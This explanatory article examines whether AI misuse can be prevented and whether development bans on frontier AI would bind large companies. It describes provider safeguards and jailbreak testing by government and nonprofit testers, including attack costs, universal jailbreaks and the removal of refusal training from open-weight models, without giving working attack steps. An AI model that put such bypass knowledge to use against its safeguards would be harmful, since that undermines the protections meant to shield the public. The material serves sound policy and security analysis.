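# Can AI misuse be prevented, and would a ban on AI development bind large companies?

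## The argument and the terms it depends on

People who debate artificial intelligence (AI) often ask whether anyone can stop its use for harm and whether banning its development would help. Companies that sell AI systems build technical barriers into them, and legislators forbid some applications. Since 2023, some scientists, politicians and members of the public have gone further and called for a halt to building the most advanced systems. Critics reply that large companies would ignore a ban while everyone else obeyed it, and that the lawbreakers would end up owning the technology. Others answer that large companies are easier to control than the critics think, and that rules do some good even when some people break them.

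### Terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. For example, someone misuses a chatbot by having it write a message that appears to come from a grandson in trouble, then sending it to a pensioner to get money. A chatbot that gives an honest user the wrong dose of a medicine has malfunctioned, which calls for different remedies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, also distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions. It treats scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well-documented misuses, though there is little data on how common or severe they are. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers also use general-purpose AI in their hacking. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could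 not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

A safeguard is a technical or operational measure that a provider uses to try to stop misuse of its model. Training a chatbot to refuse to write the grandson message is a safeguard, and so is closing the accounts of users who keep asking for it.

A use ban is a law that forbids a particular application of AI, such as making fake nude pictures of a classmate, no matter which model the offender uses. A development ban forbids building a class of AI systems, whatever their intended use. Under such a law, a company could not train a model above the permitted limit even if it planned to sell it only as a homework tutor. People call a temporary development ban a pause or a moratorium.

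A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the model behind the newest paid version of ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. For example, a student can install one of Alibaba's Qwen models on a laptop and run it offline. Alibaba cannot recall that copy, and no provider sees what the student types.

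### The demand for a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later passed 31,000.

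Developers went on training larger models, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat a law, because the letter was a request with no penalty. Few people defended the six-month pause as a plan, either. Later in 2023 a member of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI, and according to *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a plain six-month pause. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so progress might jump when it ended.

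In its next statement, released on 22 October 2025, the institute replaced the fixed term with conditions. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which sets a higher bar. A system could meet the first definition but not the second, so legislators would have to choose one to write an enforceable law.

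The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatories. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the poll deserves some caution because the institute campaigns on the issue. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

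By September 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had turned the demand into bills, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combined a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced development. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, but some people who want strict rules did not. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported a federal AI agency and was open to a pause of several years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country as too broad and certain to leave the United States behind. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at AI that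 repeatedly designs and builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

The people behind these proposals worry about more than misuse. The 2023 letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also the loss of control over civilisation. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues for a ban on the grounds that no one could control such systems. He wants Britain to prohibit them at home before building a coalition of states to prohibit them everywhere. A development ban would also leave existing models in use. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents it as an advantage that ChatGPT would not have to go away. Fraudsters could therefore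 keep using it as they do now. A development ban can prevent only the misuse that needs a stronger model than people already have.

### The sceptical argument

The case against a development ban runs as follows.

1. Safeguards and use bans leak, so some people misuse AI in spite of them.
2. Some people therefore propose to ban the development of advanced AI.
3. Large companies have the money and the motive to ignore the ban.
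4. Smaller and more scrupulous developers obey it.
5. The companies that broke the ban end up owning the technology.
6. A ban is therefore worse than no ban.

Different critics supply different parts of this chain. Alexander states the middle step most directly, arguing that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so unless enforcement also reaches the unwilling, the pause hurts the careful ones for no gain. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, warns similarly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But Anthropic is describing a voluntary pause. A law would bind the other developers too, and Anthropic prefers that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers. Its worry therefore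 supports a binding rule at least as much as it counts against one.

The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. That is roughly 7% per attempt if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Open-weight models are harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards, and these models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. This evidence shows that safeguards can be bypassed, but it does not show that they are useless. People have also proposed bans on AI development, though the weaknesses in safeguards only partly explain those proposals.

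The claim about large companies mixes an observation with predictions. The companies have money and a motive, as shown by the hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investments that AI developers have announced. The claim also predicts that they would break a law to protect that investment, that smaller developers would obey it, and that the violators would own the technology. No government has yet put a development ban on frontier models into force, so evidence on these predictions has to come from other laws and other industries.

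The conclusion that a ban is worse than none also requires a comparison with the world without a ban, in which a few rich companies already lead. It also depends on two predictions both coming true, that large companies will break the ban and that small ones will obey it. If the large companies obey, or if the small ones cheat too, no one will come to dominate AI development through uneven compliance.

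### What "ignore" can mean

Much of the disagreement about large companies comes from the word "ignore", which can describe four quite different kinds of conduct.

The plainest way to ignore a ban is open defiance, in which a company trains a forbidden model in full view and either pays the fines or dares the government to prosecute. The phrase "they would just ignore it" suggests this, but the more careful critics expect other kinds of evasion, as Belrose (2023) does in the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*.

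One of them is concealment. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would appear in the countries that paused, train their models remotely on hardware in countries that had not, and take less care over safety than lawful laboratories. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that the US government would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. Unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses, data and computing power are, on this view, easy to get and have endless lawful uses.

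A company may also move its training or its researchers to a country without a ban, possibly without breaking any law. Belrose thought that the least safety-conscious researchers would be the ones to join foreign laboratories, in some cases by working remotely.

Finally, a company can change or delay the rule. Brookings expected an immediate court challenge to any American moratorium, partly on the untested theory that the First Amendment gives a company the right to train a model on data it has lawfully obtained. Belrose expected some models to fall outside the legal definition of "frontier", for instance by using fewer parameters more efficiently. Belrose also expected political pressure to lift the pause to grow as other countries caught up.

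The distinction affects which remedy would work and whether the argument holds. Heavy penalties may deter defiance, but they do not stop a company from challenging the ban in court. Inspectors and whistleblower protections address concealment, treaties or export controls on chips address relocation, and better drafting addresses loopholes. The claim that violators end up owning the technology holds only if they gain something that law-abiding rivals lack. Secret training would give them that, but a court ruling that suspends the whole ban would not, because it frees law-abiding developers too.

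### The counter-position

One reply is that large companies could not ignore a ban, because they are few and well known, and their buildings, bank accounts and executives are within reach of the law. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most people do not own dozens of top-end AI chips or run huge data centres, so a narrow ban could still cover those who do. This can be consistent with the Brookings claim that computing power is easy to get, because small amounts are widely available but the amounts a frontier model requires are not.

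The dispute therefore depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and that amount falls over time. Alexander accepts that regulators can plausibly control the flow of supercomputers, at least within their own country, but he expects training methods and chips to improve until much smaller machines are enough. The reply is strong for a company whose property is in the country that passes the ban, soon after it passes. It is weaker for companies with property elsewhere, and it weakens for all companies as the years pass.

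The other reply is that rules would still be worth having even though some developers would break them. David Manheim, who argued for a regulated pause in the 2023 debate, said that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. His examples were the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, and arms treaties that left fewer countries with nuclear weapons than there would have been without them. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of nuclear weapons because many countries did build them. Manheim later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

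Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that governments in the United States regulate new drugs, nuclear power, housing and even hairdressing, often more strictly than the two writers would like. These cases show that a government can slow an industry many people want to grow, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop one with military value. Belrose raises that objection to the comparison with chemical weapons, arguing that governments could give those up because they were far less useful than advanced AI would be.

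The value of partial compliance with a rule depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Fraud adds up case by case, so preventing half of it does half as much good as preventing all of it. But if a single uncontrollable system were enough to cause a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a ban that nine in ten developers obeyed would only delay it. Alexander can imagine even a total halt delaying it by no more than a few decades. The case for imperfect rules is therefore strongest for misuse, where existing rules and barriers can be judged by how much they prevent.

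## How AI services block harmful requests, and how often they fail

Most people use the strongest AI models through a hosted service, sending requests over the internet to a model that runs on the provider's computers. The provider can therefore check each request, withhold an answer and close an account. These safeguards have become much harder to get past since 2024 at some companies and for some subjects, but skilled testers still manage it. It is less clear how much real misuse the safeguards prevent, because there is little public data.

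### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released in September 2026, to write a program that breaks into a hospital's patient records. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, a small detector called a probe first screens the request by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If these suggest that the request concerns cybersecurity, the system passes the conversation to a safety classifier, a separate language model. The system then uses the results from both the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block the conversation.

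Anthropic trained this classifier on exchanges that broke its rules. It altered the examples to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because it thinks they make widespread abuse possible.

A provider can check the answer as well as the request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a service in which one classifier screens each request and another reads the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. The second check can catch a request that looked like a school exercise but produced a working attack.

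The model itself may also refuse a request that the classifiers miss. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to follow written principles that rule out help with certain harms. If three barriers each missed one attempt in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attempt in a thousand would get past all three. But a disguise that gets past one barrier may well get past the next, so the real protection is probably weaker.

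When Fable's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity, the user usually sees a notice, and an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A user blocked by mistake therefore gets a weaker answer rather than none.

Other safeguards work after the conversation has ended. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days to help it spot attacks spread over many requests. In the service that Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps making suspicious requests first loses access temporarily, then gets a warning, and is finally banned. A staff member reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities.

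### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, with this margin, a user who slightly fools the classifier that screens requests gets only something innocent, rather than the dangerous material they would get if it blocked only clearly dangerous requests. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

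Blocking was most extreme in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so a request for help with a blood test result could be sent to a weaker model. In August the company retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

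When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
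| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Although the classifier labels almost every request correctly, about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If the provider cut the share of harmless requests that are wrongly flagged to 0.1%, the classifier would still block about ten harmless requests for every harmful one. A single flag is therefore poor evidence against a user, and a provider that closed accounts after one flag would mostly punish innocent people.

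These numbers are invented, and providers rarely publish the real ones. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model. But a session can contain many requests, and the figure does not show how many of the blocked requests were harmful. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that some users had already complained that filters on Anthropic's earlier models blocked harmless requests.

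Wrong flags can also drop because a company changes its rules, even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the company's new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer wrong flags. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let everyone use the model to find flaws in source code, which mostly helps the people who maintain the software. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers use more often because they lack the source code.

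### Repeated attempts and closed accounts

The table covers only one attempt at each harmful request, but a real attacker can rephrase a blocked request and send it again. A classifier that misses 1% of requests therefore gives little protection against someone who can spend a few hours trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100.

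*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models on 7,826 harmful goals, using hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. A panel of three AI judges checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the successes came from programs that adjusted each attempt based on the previous one.

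Account bans help by limiting how many attempts an attacker can make from each account. If the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance of success per account falls to about 5%, and an attacker needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. How much this helps depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Opening 20 is easy if each needs only an email address, but much harder if each needs a different person's identity document.

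Account bans work less well against organised groups than against a lone fraudster, because a group with staff and money can keep opening new accounts if the checks are weak. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models' abilities by training a rival model on their answers often use thousands of fake accounts.

### One model with two levels of access

Some honest users trigger the classifiers every day. A security engineer who tests a bank's defences asks for the same things as an attacker, and would soon lose their account if the service banned users after a certain number of flags. Anthropic addresses this by selling the same model with different safeguards to different people.

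On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who defend important software. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer so that the partners can use its full hacking skills to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for access through two verification programmes. A biologist who passes gets looser safeguards for biology only.

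The gap between the two products can be large. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in an old version of Firefox into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. Fable 5.1 has the same ability, but its classifiers intervened so consistently on tests of hacking skill that Anthropic considers its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. That result applies to users who don't try to get around the classifiers. Someone who did get around them could use the stronger abilities, which remain in the model.

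Vetting also has drawbacks. A partner's employee could misuse the access or lose a password, and a small foreign hospital may find it harder to qualify than a large American bank would. In September 2026 only organisations in the United States could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to change that.

### How testers measure jailbreaks

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Its experts pose as attackers and try to extract answers that each company's rules forbid. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the answers these experts got were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

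UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes on the older system, because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. On the newer one, the expert needed a new attack and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

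This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI described a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. UK AISI also found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes the variation mainly to how much money and work each company puts into its defences.

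In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. It succeeded on every harmful cybersecurity request tested, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The security company Penligent reports that UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, and that OpenAI blocked those specific attacks.

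Fable 5 held up better, though accounts of how much better differ. Anthropic paid outside testers to attack it for more than 1,000 hours, and they found no universal jailbreak. At launch, the company said UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a short test. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), UK AISI's work in the same test produced a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks within days. Three weeks after launch, Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

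Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it lets the user work with the model as though it had no safeguards. A jailbreak that works on many requests but needs adjusting for each new task might not meet that definition and still be useful to a criminal. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company also rejected a hacker's early claim to have broken Fable 5, saying it was not a real jailbreak.

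Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker can already do, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easy they are to find. The Amazon report that led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June 2026 shows why the first criterion matters. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the demonstration with other models, all of them could do the same, including much weaker ones. So by Anthropic's account, its safeguards had failed, but the failure gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests.

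To compare companies, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

- For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area tested, from chemical weapons to hacking. Hacking alone cost $24.
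- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for less than $300.
- Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its method would need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either.

FAR.AI's figures, including the $14,000, assume a low-effort attacker using a ready-made toolkit, so they don't guarantee that a model would withstand a more skilled one. FAR.AI found that expertise could increase the number of successful attacks on some models tenfold. That may be why the GPT-5.6 family resisted this test after UK AISI's experts had repeatedly broken it, though OpenAI's fixes may also have helped. The evidence suggests that the best safeguards now stop amateurs and cheap automated attacks, and slow experts down without reliably stopping them.

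FAR.AI also found that every weakness it exploited was of a known type that other companies already defend against. Grok and Gemini were therefore easy to break mostly because their developers had not added those defences. This also affects users of better-protected models, because an attacker whose request Claude blocks can try Grok next.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

A company can't tell whether its model is safe to release just from knowing that a jailbreak takes seven hours. That much work would discourage someone with a trivial request, but perhaps not someone who has already spent months planning an attack. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate harm from the effort a jailbreak takes. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, covers projects that take a novice at least two weeks and could cause large-scale harm.

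The developer first hires testers to get a set of harmful requests answered, and records how long they take. When it would have banned a tester's account, it tells them and adds a time penalty instead, since a real ban would interrupt the work. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

These times go into a formula for the expected harm per year:

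*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of people who attempt the project each year, and *D* is the damage that one success would cause. *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on the project, and *f(t)* describes how the time people are willing to spend varies. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates *R* without the AI model and again with the protected model. The difference, called uplift, is the harm that the model adds.

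Safeguards reduce *R* by making the project take longer. In a hypothetical case, 100 people a year attempt a project, and everyone who persists to the end succeeds.

| | Time needed | People who persist | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 days | 2 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 30 days | 40 | 38 successes |
| Model with safeguards | 90 days | 5 | 3 successes |

In this case, anyone willing to spend 60 extra days getting around the safeguards still succeeds, but most people give up first. The method therefore explains how safeguards that experts can break may still prevent most of the harm.

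New jailbreaks can appear after release, so the developer keeps testing and promises to respond within a month. It could improve the classifier or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. In a simulation where someone published a universal jailbreak overnight, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because people misusing the model still needed time to finish their projects. With the example numbers used, a one-month response would have been fast enough.

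The paper describes its formula as a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such a project or how long they would persist, so developers would have to rely on expert guesses. The method also works poorly for quick harms. The fake message from a grandson takes one request and a few seconds, so a month is far too slow. The calculation covers only one company's model. If an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model for $58, strong safeguards reduce the harm this company adds but may barely change the total.

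UK AISI makes a more modest case for safeguards. It expects that developing a model with any given ability will keep getting cheaper, so eventually someone will offer that ability without good protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay that moment. UK AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer, during which software companies can repair flaws and governments can prepare.

### What a model cannot know about its user

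All of these measurements concern requests that a safeguard should block. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that many harmful uses begin with a harmless request, a problem that would remain even if nobody found another jailbreak. A phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a dangerous link, may just remind someone of a deadline and ask them to click. The danger is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

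Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping one. Even if a model wrote only true statements, propagandists could use them and add the misleading context themselves. They therefore want most defences placed where the harm happens, such as email filters that catch dangerous links no matter who wrote the message. They make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever the user intends, such as sexual images of children.

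Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 to keep the rare weapons builder from misusing it. In August 2026 it was still sending professional biology research to a weaker model. The company says that harmful and beneficial work can look alike, since a scientist who makes a live vaccine has to grow the germ that causes the disease. It also warns that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

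But a provider has more information than the model. It can see, for example, that an account asked for 400 personal messages to pensioners in one night, each written as if from a different grandson. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider this kind of review much easier than judging single requests, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and a real attack can later reveal what they were for. They add that the risk of a ban or prosecution may deter some people. Identity checks also help, since a request for help growing a virus is less suspicious from a vaccine laboratory that Anthropic has vetted than from an account opened yesterday under a false name.

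*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that whether a protection belongs in the model or elsewhere depends on the case. This seems right, and the two sides don't disagree by much. Blocking a subject works reasonably well when few people have a legitimate need for it and the provider can vet those who do, as with the riskier parts of virology, but it works badly for emails, which nearly everyone writes. Blocking is therefore likely to help least against everyday fraud, more of which has to be prevented by account reviews and by protections at banks and email services.

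Account review can also fail when a careful criminal spreads requests over several accounts or companies, so that no single provider sees the pattern. Review also requires the provider to keep records of what people write, which many businesses dislike. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that stores these records on the customer's own cloud and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. This protects trade secrets, but a dishonest customer would be reviewing itself, and detecting its misuse would then depend largely on the automated checks.

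### Evidence of real misuse

It is harder to establish how attackers have actually used AI models than to test what they could do with them. FAR.AI states that people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosives and develop ways to break into computers, but it gives no count of cases and does not say how much the models contributed.

Anthropic has published more about attempts to copy its models than most companies have about any kind of abuse, and it describes these attempts as industrial in scale. They are not a typical example of misuse, because the immediate aim is usually to build a competing product, but Anthropic treats them as a safety problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. The attempts show that large groups can hold thousands of accounts on a hosted service, at least for a time.

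Government reports give more information about motives for misusing AI than about actual misuse. Anthropic cites the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such states might want help from a frontier model, but the assessment does not show that any of them got it. A state with its own scientists is also very different from the novice in Clymer and colleagues' calculation.

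Providers publish few figures on misuse, and those figures need careful reading. A company can count only the misuse it detects, so a fall in the number of banned accounts could mean that there was less abuse or that abusers had become better at hiding it. Blocking a request does not necessarily prevent a crime, because the person may never have meant to act on the answer. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked and called on companies to publish regular reports on misuse. Useful reports would have to show how many harmful requests the service answered before it closed each account, and whether anyone came to harm.

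Even that would not show what banned users do next. Some give up, some open a new account or move to a provider with weaker safeguards, and some download an open-weight model.

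## Models that anyone can download and modify

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account that a provider could close. No classifier checks their requests unless they install one. They can also retrain the model to change what it will and won't do.

### What a developer gives up at release

When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, it trained a new classifier and then put the model back on sale. A developer that has published its model's weights can't do this. It can post a safer version, but the old copies keep working and people can pass them on. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), such a developer permanently loses the power to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, choose who gets access and withdraw the model. For the same reason, a treaty could hardly contain a model that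 people have already downloaded.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, because that training is part of the model. But users can retrain the model until it stops refusing, for far less than it costs to build one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing time. Only one person has to pay this, since others can download the altered copy.

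Permanence also appeals to honest users. If a hospital builds its record-keeping around a downloaded model, the developer can't change or discontinue that copy, and the hospital can keep patient data on site.

### A head start of a few months

The best open models still trail the best closed ones, so a safeguard on a closed model can delay misuse until open models catch up. In December 2025, UK AISI used other organisations' data to estimate that the gap in general ability was 4 to 8 months. In July 2026, it published its own measurements of hacking ability. Through most of 2025, open models performed about as well as closed models released 6 to 10 months earlier. For the two open models it tested in 2026, the gap was 4 to 7 months.

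UK AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that usually require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other was a set of simulated networks that the model had to attack without human help. The main network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates a human expert could complete in about 20 hours.

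| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |

To take the first row as an example, suppose a hospital used Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to look for weak points in its network. At that time, an attacker who wanted equal help with short tasks had to use a model run by a company that could check requests and close accounts. In June, the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which the attacker could download and which was equally good at those tasks. The hospital therefore had about four months to fix what it had found, which is enough time to install updates but probably not to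 replace an old patient database.

The figures are rough. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model that gets stuck partway through a simulated attack may be bad at carrying out long plans rather than at hacking. UK AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The gap also differs between models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best available at the time. UK AISI reports that a joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

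In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute could not tell from its July results whether open models would make the same jump. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks that exploit software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open model for hacking.

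The committee chairmen conclude that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But a five-month gap is only slightly shorter, and it falls within the range UK AISI had measured. The evidence fits a short, fairly steady gap better than one that suddenly collapsed.

The head start also depends on the safeguards holding, because it ends when any poorly protected model, open or closed, reaches the same ability. FAR.AI needed only $58 to break Grok 4.5's safeguards, so an attacker may not have to wait for an open release.

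Once an open model catches up, it may also be much cheaper to use. UK AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model.

Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had settled the dispute over who should have access to the strongest hacking models. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren is right that restricting access can't keep an ability from criminals for long, but the delay is still valuable if defenders use it.

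### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the ability to fulfill them. Some developers try to prevent the model from gaining that ability by removing dangerous material from its training data. A user who wants the ability then has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

Developers of open biological models rely on leaving dangerous data out of training more than on any other safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. But the research group Epoch AI found at least one safeguard on only 1.4% of biological AI models other than frontier language models, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

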